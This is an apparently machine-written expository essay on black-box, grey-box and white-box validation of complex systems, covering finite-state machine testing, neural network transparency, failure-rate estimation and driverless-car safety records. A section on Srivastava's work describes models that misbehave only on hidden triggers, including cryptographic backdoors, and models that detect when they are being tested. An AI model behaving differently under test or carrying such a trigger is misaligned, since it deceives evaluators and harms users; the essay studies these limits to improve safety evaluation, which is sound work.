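# White-box and black-box validation of complex systems, and its use for AI in high-stakes decisions

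## Black-box and white-box analysis, and what validation means

Black-box analysis examines a system using only its inputs and outputs. White-box analysis also uses the system's internals, such as its source code, its wiring or, for a neural network, the numbers it has learned. Grey-box analysis covers the cases in between, where the analyst has partial knowledge, such as activity logs or a design diagram. Engineers and scientists use all three to judge whether a complex system is fit for its job. The choice among them matters for AI systems that influence medical, legal and financial decisions, because these systems are fairly easy to test but their internals are very hard to interpret.

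A household thermostat illustrates the difference. A black-box tester turns the dial to 20 degrees, warms and cools the sensor, and records when the heating switches on and off. She concludes that it starts at 19.5 degrees and stops at 20.5. A white-box analyst with the firmware (the program stored in the device) can read both thresholds directly, and may also find a line that shuts the heating off after twelve hours of continuous running. The black-box tester would have found that rule only by keeping the sensor cold for twelve hours, which she had no particular reason to do. But reading the code would not reveal that this unit's sensor reads two degrees too high. A grey-box analyst might have no code but a month of logs showing that the heating once cut out on a freezing night, which is enough to suspect a timer and know which test to run next.

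The black box began as a practical problem in electrical engineering. Ross Ashby, a pioneer of cybernetics (the study of control and communication in machines and animals), described it in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). An engineer is given a sealed box with terminals for input and output, and has to deduce what he can about its contents. In practice, when a secret, sealed bomb-sight went wrong, somebody had to decide without opening it whether to send it back for repair or scrap it. Ashby thought a clinician uses the same method to test a patient with brain damage, and a child uses it to work out a door handle.

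In the second edition of *Cybernetics* (1961), the mathematician Norbert Wiener defined a white box as a circuit built to a definite structural plan to secure an input-output relation chosen beforehand. People now use the term more loosely, for any analysis in which the analyst can inspect the internals, whether or not anyone planned them. A neural network with published weights meets only the modern definition, and much of the trouble with such networks arises because their internals can be inspected but were not built to a plan.

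*A General Black Box Theory* (Bunge, 1963) put the outside view into mathematical form. The theory covers any physical, biological or social system that exchanges stimuli and responses with its surroundings. Bunge called it superficial because it ignores the structure of the box, and he meant it to show the limits of the approach as well as its scope. Software testers use the same vocabulary, but unlike Ashby's engineer, they can often open the box. They may still write tests from the specification alone, to keep the programmer's assumptions out of them.

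### Verification and validation

Verification means checking that a system meets a stated specification. Validation means checking that it does what its users need in its real setting. Suppose the thermostat's specification requires it to hold the sensor within half a degree of the dial. A unit that does this passes verification. If the installer has put the sensor directly above a radiator, the rest of the room sits at 16 degrees and the same unit fails validation, with no fault anywhere in its code. (Some fields swap the two words, as the industrial engineer Yaman Barlas (2016) notes in *Credibility, validity and testing of Dynamic Simulation Models*.)

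Verification and validation can each use black-box or white-box methods. An engineer can verify the thermostat by testing it against the specification or by reasoning about its program. Anyone with a second thermometer could detect the misplaced sensor.

*Model Validation in System Dynamics* (Barlas, 1994) defines validation as establishing confidence in the usefulness of a model for its purpose, so validation always depends on the purpose and is a matter of degree. Barlas also describes a weakness of standard significance tests that applies well beyond simulation models. The validator starts from the hypothesis that the model and the real system agree, then looks for evidence against it. Finding such evidence is informative, but failing to find it supports the model only weakly, and that is the result the validator hopes for.

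### Right outputs for the wrong reasons

Barlas distinguishes two things that "the model is valid" might mean. He developed the distinction for system dynamics, a method of simulating populations, firms or economies as networks of feedback loops, and set it out in full in *Formal aspects of model validity and validation in system dynamics* (1996). A model has behaviour validity if its outputs match those of the real system. It has structure validity if its internal relations match those of the real system, so that its outputs are right for the right reasons. Barlas puts structure validity first for causal models, so a critic can refute one by showing that a single equation conflicts with a known causal relationship, even if the model's outputs fit the data well.

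Earlier simulation experiments show why he was so strict. In *Tests of Model Behavior That Can Detect Structural Flaws*, Barlas simulated an epidemic to stand in for reality. People caught the disease, recovered and eventually became susceptible again, which produced waves of infection about 32 months apart on top of a growing population. He then built a deliberately wrong model in which immunity was permanent, which should have eliminated the waves. But he raised the population growth rate until enough newborns entered the susceptible group to start new waves, and tuned the other parameters to fit the observed curve. The wrong model then matched the curve closely enough to pass the standard comparisons of output.

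It came apart when he changed the conditions:

- With recovery switched off, infections in the "real" epidemic shot up and then steadily declined, while the wrong model went on producing waves on a rising trend.
- With fertility halved, the real waves kept their pattern and only the upward trend flattened. In the wrong model the gap between waves stretched from about 35 months to 60.
- With population growth removed, the real epidemic oscillated around a constant level. The wrong model gave a single rise and fall.

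These tests use outputs to reveal structure, which is encouraging for anyone who can't see inside a system. But Barlas could change the model's parameters, and he knew how "reality" would respond because he had written it. An analyst studying an actual epidemic would have to predict the response from theory or expert opinion, as Barlas acknowledges.

How much a model's structure matters depends on its use. Barlas classes models for short-term statistical forecasting as black-box and holds that their credibility lies in their fit to real data, while that of models that guide a change of policy lies in the relations inside them. This seems right, because in the epidemic example the wrong model worked well until something changed.

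### What there is to read in a neural network

A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes from a large set of learned numbers rather than from rules that somebody wrote, as in an ordinary program. The simplest kind is the perceptron, which Frank Rosenblatt described in 1958. It takes inputs that are each 0 or 1, multiplies each by a number called a weight, adds the results, and outputs 1 if the sum exceeds a threshold. For example, a perceptron with two inputs, weights of 0.6 each and a threshold of 1 computes "and", because one active input gives only 0.6 while two give 1.2. With a threshold of 0.5, one active input is enough, so it computes "or".

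Modern networks stack many layers of such units, usually with a smoother function in place of the hard threshold, and each layer's outputs are the inputs to the next. Weights, activations and gradients all matter for analysis. The network learns its weights in training, and they determine its behaviour. Activations are the intermediate numbers that the units compute while processing a particular input, so a new photograph gives new activations. A gradient is the rate at which an output changes as an input or a weight changes. In the two-input unit, the sum is 0.6 times the first input plus 0.6 times the second, so its gradient with respect to the first input is 0.6.

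To train a network, a program measures the network's error on some examples and computes the gradient, which is how that error would change with each weight. It then moves every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats the process many times. People choose the network's layout, the data and the training procedure, but not the final weights, which number in the billions in large systems.

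### Why access is not understanding

Anyone who holds the weights can read every number in the network and calculate every activation for any input. Ashby's engineer had no such access to the bomb-sight. Yet the network's workings can remain unknown, in a sense that the philosopher Kathleen Creel (2020) makes precise in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*. Creel points out that an observer with the weights and an image could trace the response of thousands of units and predict how the network will classify the image, but still not know why the network got it right, how much each unit contributed, or why a different network sorts the same images differently.

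Creel's explanation is that "transparency" runs together three kinds of knowledge:

- **Functional transparency** is knowledge of the algorithm, the high-level rules that turn inputs into outputs. For the thermostat: on below 19.5 degrees, off above 20.5.
- **Structural transparency** is knowledge of how the code carries out that algorithm, meaning which lines do what and how they interact.
- **Run transparency** is knowledge of what happened on a particular occasion, with that hardware and that data. For the thermostat, it would include the fact that the sensor read two degrees high last Tuesday.

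A person with a network's weights has much of the structural transparency, at least for a small network, and can record any single run, but lacks functional transparency. Creel specifies that the unknown algorithm is the one the network has learned, since engineers know the procedure used to train it.

Each kind of transparency can occur without the others, even in ordinary software. Scientists on the Dark Energy Survey, a large astronomy project, ran the same calculation through two standard cosmology programs, CLASS and CAMB. By comparing the outputs, they found coding errors that the field had not known about, although the code had always been available to read. Reading the code also cannot reveal some faults that occur in a particular run. For example, cosmic rays flip bits in the electronics of balloon-borne telescopes and corrupt their data.

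The philosopher Paul Humphreys instead held that a process is transparent if one could slow it down and examine each step between input and output. Creel replies that every program can be broken into such steps, that checking them all could take longer than a human lifetime, and that someone who finished might still not see how the steps combine to produce the result. I think this reply succeeds for neural networks, because each step is an easily understood multiplication or addition. Humphreys also concluded in 2004 that where opacity can't be eliminated, scientists should stop insisting on transparency and improve their models by trial and error, treating them partly as black boxes. Creel considers this premature because partial transparency is often enough for a given task.

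One of Creel's examples illustrates the difference between behaviour and structure. Google researchers generated the images that best matched the category "dumbbell" in a network that recognised objects in photographs. The images showed dumbbells with forearms and biceps attached. The network had been labelling pictures successfully, partly by detecting arms, and Creel doubts that engineers would have discovered this from its correct labels alone. The researchers treated the arms as a flaw. Creel observes that this was a judgement about what a dumbbell is, since people make dumbbells to lift them. Anyone who says that a system gets the right answer for the wrong reasons needs a view about which reasons are right.

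Secrecy is a separate obstacle, which Creel sets aside along with the viewer's lack of expertise. A company that gives its model's weights to an outside auditor removes the secrecy and lets the auditor use methods that need weights, activations or gradients, but this does not by itself provide functional transparency. In *Seeing without knowing*, Ananny and Crawford criticise the assumption that being able to see a system means being able to know how it works and govern it.

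### The common view, and three caveats

In 2013, Luke Muehlhauser summarised a common view, without claiming a consensus, in *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the safety of advanced AI. On this view, black-box testing can provide some confidence that a system will behave as intended, and people can check it in more ways if they can also inspect it and follow how it works. But many of AI's most useful methods, including neural networks, are among the hardest to inspect. Decision trees and hand-written logical rules are easier to follow but have tended to predict less well.

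Another method is formal verification, a mathematical proof that a system meets a formal specification. It can find rare faults that testing misses. The researcher John Fox, quoted by Muehlhauser, warned in 1993 that the guarantee is only as good as the specifier's ability to anticipate the conditions and hazards of use. A system verified this way may therefore still need validation.

People want more than test results when a failure could do serious harm. Nusser (2009), another of Muehlhauser's sources, defines a safety-related system as one whose failure can lead to serious consequences, such as death, injury, environmental harm or the loss of equipment, and adds that a wrong decision in such a system is often impossible to put right. Serious harm that is hard to reverse is a reasonable test for any high-stakes decision, including one about a person's liberty or medical treatment. Whether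 a system meets this test depends more on its use than on the device itself. A thermostat drift of two degrees is a minor discomfort in a hallway but could kill a premature baby in an incubator. Nusser reports that specialists in safety-related fields are suspicious of neural networks, even those that are very accurate on the available data, because nobody can feasibly prove that they perform well on every possible combination of inputs.

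Muehlhauser attached three caveats to the common view, all of them open questions. First, a system of 200 logical rules might be easier to follow than a Bayesian network (a map of how variables affect one another's probabilities) with 200 nodes, but it is much less clear which is easier to follow at 100,000 of each. Second, an analyst can query the Bayesian network for the probability of a given claim, which may not be possible with the rules. Third, he doubted whether the two categories are truly distinct for this purpose. Either formalism can express a probabilistic model of the world, so the label "logic-based" may not reliably predict how transparent a system is.

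The remaining caveat concerns the user interface. It is unclear how much of a system's transparency comes from the system itself and how much from the tools people use to inspect it. Muehlhauser mentions Iran Air Flight 655, which US forces shot down partly because a warship's missile system had an unclear display. This question seems to me the most important of the three for neural networks, because better tools could make a network easier to understand without changing its weights. The term "black box" may therefore describe the current tools as much as the network.

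## What can be inferred about a system from its inputs and outputs alone

Ashby's engineer had to work out the contents of a sealed box from its terminals. In *Gedanken-experiments on Sequential Machines* (1956), the mathematician Edward Moore studied how much can be learned this way when the box contains a finite-state machine, which is always in one of a fixed number of states. In the form most testers use, each input produces an output and moves the machine to its next state, and both depend only on the input and the current state. Engineers describe turnstiles, lift controllers and network protocols as finite-state machines.

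Inputs and outputs alone don't determine a system's internal structure, because machines with different structures can behave identically. For example, a push-button lamp needs only two states, on and off, but a manufacturer could build one with four states that cycles through on, off, on, off. Both lamps respond in the same way to every sequence of presses, so the difference doesn't matter to someone who only wants light, but nobody can tell which design a lamp has by pressing its button.

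Behaviour is also hard to determine from inputs and outputs. Moore proved that for any machine and any finite experiment on it, another machine would give the same results in that experiment but behave differently in some other one. Vaandrager and Melse give a short argument for this in *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines*. If the longest test has N inputs, a faulty machine that follows the specification for the first N inputs and departs from it afterwards will pass every test. Therefore, no algorithm can identify every machine when the number of states is unknown, as the Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Automata, experiments with* notes.

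### A lock that looks broken

Combination locks were one of Moore's examples. A lock with ten keys and a secret six-digit code, such as 490271, has six states, one for each number of correct digits entered so far, from zero to five.

| Correct digits so far | Right key | Effect of the right key |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | stays shut, count goes to 1 |
| 1 | 9 | stays shut, count goes to 2 |
| 2 | 0 | stays shut, count goes to 3 |
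| 3 | 2 | stays shut, count goes to 4 |
| 4 | 7 | stays shut, count goes to 5 |
| 5 | 1 | opens, count returns to 0 |

Any other key leaves the lock shut and returns the count to 0. The full transition table has 60 entries (six states times ten keys), and anyone who has it can read the code down the middle column in a few seconds.

A tester without the table resets the lock, enters six digits and sees whether it opens. There are a million codes, so at ten seconds per attempt she may need 116 days. Until she enters the right code, the lock behaves like a broken lock that never opens, which is a machine with a single state. She can't learn from a failed attempt how close she was. A cleverer order of presses won't help much, because each press completes at most one six-digit string, so she still needs at least a million presses to rule out every code. After 999,999 failures, she still can't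 tell whether the lock is broken or opens with the one remaining code. If that code fails too, the lock may still work, because its code could have seven digits.

Locks are an extreme case. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics gives worst-case and typical figures for a related task, finding out which of two possible states a known machine started in. The worst machines with r states need r − 1 inputs, but about log log r + 4 are enough for almost all machines (a share that approaches 100 percent as r grows). For a machine with a million states, ten possible inputs and two possible outputs, that is 999,999 inputs at worst and typically about five. The entry also notes that a large share of machines with an unknown number of states can be identified, although no method works for all of them.

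This is only partly reassuring for testers, because "almost all" refers to machines with randomly filled transition tables, and few real systems are built like that. A lock is deliberately designed to be one of the exceptions. When nobody designed a system in detail, it is hard to know whether it contains anything like a lock.

### What an assumption about size buys

A tester who knows the maximum number of states is much better off. In the 1970s M. P. Vasilevskii and Tsun Chow independently found a way to construct a finite set of tests, now called the W-method, that catches every faulty machine up to a chosen size. Suppose the specification has n states and k inputs, and the real machine has at most m states. Each test starts from a reset and joins three pieces:

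1. a sequence that reaches one of the specified states and then takes one of the transitions out of it;
2. up to m − n arbitrary inputs, to pass through any extra states;
3. a sequence from a set W, chosen so that any two specified states respond differently to at least one member of the set.

A machine with at most m states that passes all these tests behaves exactly as specified, on inputs of any length.

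A turnstile, for example, has two states, locked and unlocked, and two inputs, a coin and a push. A coin unlocks it without any visible response. A push on the locked turnstile meets a closed bar, while a push on the unlocked one lets a person through and locks it again. One push distinguishes the two states, so W contains only "push". If the real turnstile has at most two states, three tests are enough: push-push, coin-coin-push and coin-push-push.

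Suppose a worn turnstile gives way on the third push in a row. It passes all three tests because none of them includes that sequence. The guarantee still holds, because it covers only machines with at most two states, and a machine that counts pushes needs more. Allowing for one extra state raises the number of tests to six, including push-push-push.

However, the number of tests grows as k^(m−n+1). For the turnstile it doubles with each extra state, so ten extra states require 3,072 tests and twenty require about 3.1 million. The same formula applies to the lock. If the specification is a lock that never opens (n = 1) and the real machine may have six states (m = 6), ten keys (k = 10) require 10^6 tests, one for each six-digit code.

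Vaandrager and Melse's slides on *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing* put the practical limit at two or three extra states. Real faults can easily add more, because each yes-or-no variable added to a program can double the number of states. Five forgotten variables could turn the two-state turnstile into one with 64 states, and testing it completely would take about 14 billion billion tests.

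A tester needs a small, trustworthy value of m, the upper bound on the system's number of states. Chow thought a bound was reasonable if the engineers had put enough effort into analysing the specification and constructing the design. *Completeness of FSM Test Suites Reconsidered* (Vaandrager, Fiterău-Broștean and Melse, 2024) points out that this amounts to assuming a white-box setting. *An Improved Conformance Testing Method* (Dorofeeva, El-Fakih and Yevtushenko) likewise describes the choice of m as an intuitive guess, based partly on knowledge of the internal structure. Peleska (2008) calls the method grey-box testing for deterministic machines. Hardware limits the number of states without any guessing, but Peleska notes that this limit is far too large to use, since one kilobyte of memory already allows 2^8192 states.

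The label "grey-box" seems right because the tests use only inputs and outputs, but the conclusion also depends on a fact about the system's internals that the tests cannot establish. It also requires other assumptions. *Test selection based on finite state model* (1991) lists complete definition, a correctly implemented reset, a limited number of states and determinism (the same inputs from the same state always give the same outputs), and notes that many specifications do not meet them.

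Under a different assumption, the same tests can catch every fault in larger machines. Vaandrager and Melse drop the limit on the total number of states and assume instead that every state lies within a few inputs of some common scenario, such as opening a connection in the normal way. Their example is a model of the FreeBSD TCP server, which handles internet connections. The model has 55 states and 13 inputs. If every state lies within two inputs of a common scenario, the W-method, run as if for two extra states, catches any fault even when the real machine has up to 9,309 states. Vaandrager and colleagues found support for the assumption in models of several widely used security protocols. The assumption would not help with the lock, where the state before opening is five correct keys away from the start.

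Despite these limits, people have learned a good deal about real devices from the outside. Frits Vaandrager's 2017 review, reproduced in part in D'Souza's *Model Learning* (2020), describes a team that built a Lego robot to press the keys of a card reader for internet banking. Their software used the reader's responses to build a four-state model, which revealed a security flaw. The model of the newer version had three states and no such flaw. Another group built models of Dutch, German, Swedish and British bank cards, using between 855 and 1,696 queries per card. Each model had four to eight states.

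Software of this kind mostly follows an algorithm that Dana Angluin published in 1987. The learner tests how the machine responds to chosen inputs and builds a hypothesis about its states. It then submits the hypothesis for checking and receives either confirmation or a counterexample, an input sequence on which the hypothesis and the machine differ. When the learner can use both tests and checks, the number it needs grows only polynomially with the size of the machine and the length of the counterexamples. A learner facing the lock would first guess that it never opens. Someone who knew the code could give "490271" as a counterexample, and the learner could then work out the rest fairly quickly.

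Nobody can answer the second kind of question from outside a real device, so testers replace it with a finite set of tests, which face the same difficulty as in the lock example. The bank-card models may well be correct, but the queries cannot establish this without a bound on the number of states a card can have.

### Learning systems, and the limits of reading code

The same problem is worse for systems that learn. Klaus Jantke and his co-workers studied it in a simple mathematical setting called inductive inference. A learner receives the values of an unknown function one at a time and, after each value, guesses a program that computes the function. Given 0, 1, 4 and 9, for example, it might guess a program that squares numbers. It has learned the function if its guess eventually stops changing and is correct. The validator must determine whether the learner can learn every function in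 a given class.

The class of functions is usually infinite, and each function has infinitely many values, but any testing is finite. A learner that has held the right guess for a thousand values may change it at the next one. A validator who gets no answer also can't tell a slow learner from one that will never respond.

Jantke and Herrmann (1999), in *Lattices of Knowledge in Intelligent Systems Validation*, conclude from a case study of inductive inference learners that black-box validation does not work. They add that white-box validation can succeed only if the validator may assume that the system belongs to some known subclass. They admit that generalising is risky, but because inductive inference is a narrow and well-understood field, they doubt that validation can do better in areas with fewer constraints.

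Knowing the subclass can make validation easier. Suppose the validator knows that a learner works through a fixed list of programs, all of which always give an answer, and keeps the first one that fits the data so far. She then only has to check that the list contains a program for every function in the class, without watching the learner learn. If it does, the learner will eventually discard any wrong program it is using and stay with a right one. Checking the list may still be difficult, but it means examining one list rather than running an endless series of trials.

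A better expert cannot always make up for the missing knowledge. In *Towards TCS Concepts for Characterizing Expertise in Learning Systems Validation*, Grieser, Jantke and Lange represent expertise as an oracle, an imaginary source of correct answers to a set of yes-or-no questions, possibly including ones that no program could answer. They prove that for any such oracle there is a learnable class for which even an expert with its help cannot generate complete test data. Their companion paper, *Towards the Validation of Inductive Learning Systems* (1998), shows that anyone with the expertise to validate a learner also has the expertise to solve its learning problem. Both results concern complete validation, so they do not rule out useful partial checks.

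Having the code does not remove the need for a known subclass, because of a theorem Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953. If a property depends only on what a program computes, and some programs have it while others don't, then no algorithm can decide for every program whether the program has that property.

Even complete access to a system's code does not always make it possible to determine what the system will do. Suppose a lock runs one step of a program P each time somebody presses a key, and opens only when P finishes. An algorithm that could determine from any lock's code whether the lock ever opens could also determine whether any program ever finishes. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can do that. The lock's code is only a few lines longer than P, but if P is hard enough, an analyst who has all of it is no better able to predict whether the lock will open than the person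 pressing keys. Beick (1999) states a corresponding limit for learning systems, that it is generally undecidable whether a given system can solve a given learning problem.

Rice's theorem rules out a single method that works for every program, but people often prove things about particular programs. The theorem also assumes unlimited memory. A neural network of fixed size that performs a fixed number of calculations per answer always finishes, so the theorem doesn't prevent anyone from deciding what a single pass through it can produce, although the amount of computation required is still an obstacle.

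### Rare in testing, common in use

Most people who test AI systems would settle for a good estimate, rather than certainty, of how much harm the system will do in use. If the tests resemble real use, this is an ordinary statistical problem. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) considers what happens if they don't. One of its examples is a self-driving car whose test data contain very little snow, bought by someone who lives where it snows on nearly every trip. A model that detects when it is being tested could produce the same mismatch between tests and use.

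In Srivastava's setting a model behaves badly only on certain inputs, called triggers. A trigger turns up with probability ε in a random test and probability δ in use. Each output has a loss between 0 (harmless) and 1 (as bad as possible), and L is the difference between the average loss on triggers and on other inputs. The tester wants to estimate the average loss in use, and has the results of m random tests. Srivastava compares an unsafe model with a safe one that behaves identically except on the triggers:

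1. One test misses the triggers with probability 1 − ε, so all m tests miss them with probability (1 − ε)^m.
2. If they all miss, the two models give the same results, and the tester has no evidence about which one she has.
3. In use, the two average losses differ by at least δL. An estimate on the wrong side of the midpoint between them is therefore off by at least δL/2.
4. If the two models are equally likely, an estimate based on identical results falls on the wrong side half the time. The expected error is therefore at least ½ × δL/2 × (1 − ε)^m, which is (δL/4)(1 − ε)^m.

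Since this is an average over the two models, the expected error must be at least this large for one of them, whatever method the tester uses. The bound can be doubled. The distances from any estimate to the two true values add up to at least δL, so when the results are identical the average error is at least δL/2.

Suppose the trigger appears in one test in a million but in one use in ten, and the unsafe model's loss is 1 on triggers and 0 otherwise. Then ε is 0.000001, δ is 0.1 and L is 1. After 100,000 tests, the chance of having seen no trigger is about 90 percent, so Srivastava's bound is 0.025 × 0.905, or about 0.023. The sharper version gives 0.045. An error of this size is large, because the true average loss is either 0 or 0.1. A tester who reports zero risk after 100,000 clean results will be right if the model is safe, but will underestimate the average loss by 0.1 if it is unsafe.

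To have a 95 percent chance of seeing the trigger at least once, she needs (1 − ε)^m to fall to 0.05, which takes about ln(20)/ε tests, or 3 million. One sighting shows that the bad behaviour exists, but she cannot infer δ from it, because an input that appears once in a million tests might appear in every tenth use or in almost none.

All this assumes that the tests are random. A tester who thinks of snow can test the car in snow, which raises ε. Srivastava has a separate theorem for testers who choose their inputs, in which the triggers are scattered unpredictably over all possible inputs. The guaranteed error is then only (εL/4)(1 − mε), or about 0.0000002 with the same ε, m and L, because triggers scattered this way are, on average, as rare in use as in testing.

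A trigger can stay hidden from a resourceful tester and still be common in use only if something steers users' inputs towards it. Srivastava constructs such a case with cryptography. Each input has two halves, and the model misbehaves if a secret function turns the second half into the first. Whoever supplies the inputs during use has a key that makes matching halves easy to produce. The tester has no key and would have to reverse the function, which is infeasible under standard but unproven assumptions.

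Internal access could make a difference here. Srivastava notes that the scheme fails if the tester can run the secret function forwards, because she can then pick any second half and compute the matching first half. An analyst with the model's weights could do this if she recognised the function in them.

Srivastava says that these are worst-case constructions and don't imply that ordinary trained models contain such triggers. They do show that passing a large number of random tests may not be reassuring, depending on what inputs the system will meet in use.

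### Why the white-box theorem proves less than it seems to

Srivastava also concludes that white-box probing gets around these barriers, but the argument for this is much weaker. The probe is a small classifier that reads from the model's internals whether an input is a trigger. Its quality, γ, is the share of triggers it flags plus the share of other inputs it does not flag, minus 1. To estimate the average loss in use to within a margin r, with a probability of at most η of a larger error, Srivastava's theorem requires 18/(γ²r²) × ln(12/η) samples from use and the same number from testing. The rarity of the trigger in testing, ε, no longer appears in the formula.

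It has disappeared partly because the theorem assumes that the probe works and that its accuracy is known. Someone who has never seen the trigger has no examples for training a probe or measuring its accuracy. In the lock example, this is like assuming a device that lights up whenever the right code is entered.

The samples from use matter even more, because the black-box tester had none. Suppose the probe is right 90 percent of the time on both kinds of input, the margin is 0.01 and the allowed chance of missing it is 5 percent. The theorem then requires about 1.5 million samples from use and another 1.5 million from testing. But if the tester can observe the losses in use, she can average them without a probe or internal access. About 18,400 samples from use are then enough by Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result that Srivastava's paper also relies on.

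A probe would be more useful if losses in deployment were hidden, as when a wrong diagnosis is discovered only years later. The tester could use the probe to count the triggers that occur in deployment, and could measure their harm in testing. But the 1.5 million test inputs would contain only one or two triggers, far too few to estimate the average loss on them. Srivastava's proof does not account for this shortage because it treats the flagged and unflagged inputs as if each group were as large as the whole sample.

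The formula that corrects the loss estimates for the probe's errors is also wrong. Suppose a model has an average loss of 0.5 both on triggers and on other inputs, so the correct overall estimate is 0.5. If the probe flags 70 percent of triggers and does not flag 90 percent of other inputs, the formula gives 0.67 for triggers and 0.33 for the rest. If triggers occur in a tenth of uses, the overall estimate is about 0.37, and more data will not improve it. Weighting each group by its size fixes the formula, but the corrected version divides by the frequency of triggers in the sample. If the sample comes from testing, that frequency is ε, so the original problem returns.

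Most of the apparent gain therefore comes from data on real use. If one use in ten involves the trigger, watching 30 uses gives a better than 95 percent chance of seeing it, whereas random testing would need 3 million tests for the same chance. On average, though, users will already have encountered the failure in three of those 30 uses.

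## Estimating failure rates by testing

In the snow example, the test data were misleading because they did not match the roads the buyer would use. Software engineers try to prevent this by working out the operational profile, the distribution of inputs a system receives in real use, and drawing their tests from it at random. For a program that flags urgent chest X-rays at one hospital, the profile might be 94 percent ordinary scans of adults, 5 percent scans from portable bedside machines and 1 percent scans of children. A tester can approximate this profile by sampling last year's archive. The share of her tests that fail then estimates the share of real uses that will fail, even if she knows nothing about how the program works.

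### How much a clean record proves

Suppose the program fails with probability p on each input drawn from the profile. As with the hidden triggers, it passes n independent tests with probability (1 − p)^n, which is very close to e^(−pn) when p is small. A tester who has seen no failures can find the largest p that would still give this result at least a 1-in-20 chance by setting e^(−pn) equal to 0.05. This gives pn = ln 20 ≈ 3, so p is about 3/n.

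After n tests without a failure, the 95 percent upper bound on a program's failure rate is about 3/n, which is 1 percent after 300 scans and 0.1 percent after 3,000. A program with a failure rate above the bound would have had at least a 95 percent chance of failing at least one test. The probability that this particular program's failure rate is below the bound may not be 95 percent, because it also depends on what the tester had reason to believe beforehand. One failure in the n tests raises the bound to about 4.7/n, and two raise it to about 6.3/n.

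For a system that runs continuously, testers count hours of operation instead of tests. Aviation rules set the best-known target, which is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of flight. By the 3/n rule, showing that a flight computer meets this target takes 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 342,000 years. The target is still reasonable. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that it leaves about a 10 percent chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems. They also note that the official figure excluded software faults.

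Testing many copies at once shortens the wait, but not by enough. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, also from 1993, Butler and Finelli consider a system that may fail once in a billion ten-hour flights. With ten copies on test, the first failure would take 114,155 years on average. With 10,000 copies it would take 114 years, and the equipment is so expensive that testers can rarely afford more than ten copies.

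Speeding up the tests helps only if the system rarely receives inputs. Butler and Finelli calculate that testing to the same target would take about 16 months on average for a system that gets one input a day, if each test takes a tenth of a second. A flight computer handles ten or more inputs a second, so its tests can't run much faster than real flight. Someone also has to decide whether each output was correct. For the X-ray program, that means paying a radiologist to read every scan, which takes far longer than running the program.

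Fixing each fault as it appears improves a system, but with diminishing returns. In a command and control system described by Littlewood and Strigini, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th and 130th failures, while the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up first, so the remaining ones tend to cause failures only rarely. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

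Testing works well for more modest targets. Littlewood and Strigini report that British guidelines for nuclear power did not allow anyone to assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands. About 30,000 tests without a failure can support a claim at that level. Plant designers therefore have to add separate safety mechanisms, so that no single program needs to be more reliable than anyone can show.

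### Driverless cars

Kalra and Paddock applied the same reasoning to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. A driverless fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that its death rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

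Showing that the cars are safer than human drivers takes longer. If they caused 20 percent fewer deaths, a study with an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference would need about 11 billion miles, or roughly 500 years with the same hundred cars. Injuries are much more common, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, so 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that the cars match the human rate.

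The robotaxi company Waymo has since reported driving almost exactly the distance in Kalra and Paddock's first example. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The company compares its crashes, regardless of fault, with those of human drivers in the same areas.

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
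|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |

The first row amounts to about 3 crashes where human drivers would have had about 58, a gap far too large to be chance. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), an outside study from a research institute funded by American insurers, also finds fewer crashes. Over about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024, there were 81 percent fewer injury crashes than with human drivers. There were 68 percent fewer police-reportable crashes overall, but only 35 percent fewer in San Francisco. The researchers had to rely on Waymo for the mileage. Other companies don't publish theirs, so nobody outside can calculate their crash rates.

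The record is too short to show whether the cars cause fewer deaths. At the 2013 national rate, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over this distance, too few for a reliable comparison. Waymo says it has not driven enough miles, and it reports deaths only as part of the wider category in the first row. The requirement of 275 million miles assumes no deaths, and a single death would raise it to about 435 million.

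The comparison is also limited to one operational profile. It leaves out freeways, and Waymo notes that none of these cities has much snow. Even among the five cities, the human rate of serious crashes is nearly four times as high in San Francisco as in Phoenix, so Waymo adjusts its benchmark to the areas where its cars drive. Someone in Minneapolis can take the record as encouraging, but it doesn't provide a failure rate for driving there in January.

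### What prior evidence is worth

So far the tester has started with no opinion about the system. Littlewood and Strigini show that she can then conclude little from testing. Under their representation of complete ignorance, a system that has run for 1,000 hours without a failure has only an even chance of running another 1,000 hours without one.

She may know more than that. Perhaps engineers have read all the code, or proved parts of it correct. Bayesian inference starts with a probability and revises it as evidence arrives, so it can combine what they found with the test results. Suppose their analysis justifies 90 percent confidence that the system has no faults. In the remaining 10 percent of cases it has faults and fails on each demand with some unknown probability p. The calculation after n clean tests runs as follows:

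1. A faultless system is certain to pass. A faulty one passes with probability (1 − p)^n.
2. The probability that the system is faulty, given that it passed, is therefore 0.1(1 − p)^n divided by 0.9 + 0.1(1 − p)^n.
3. Multiplying this by p gives the chance of failure on the next demand.

The tester doesn't know p, but she can find the value that gives the highest chance of failure on the next demand. That value is about 1/n, because the tests would almost certainly have exposed a much larger p, and a much smaller one would make failures too rare to matter much. With 1,000 tests, a system that fails on average once in 1,000 demands has a 37 percent chance of passing them all. If it does, the probability that the system is faulty drops from 10 percent to about 3.9 percent, and the chance of failure on the next demand is 3.9 percent of 1 in 1,000, or about 4 in 100,000.

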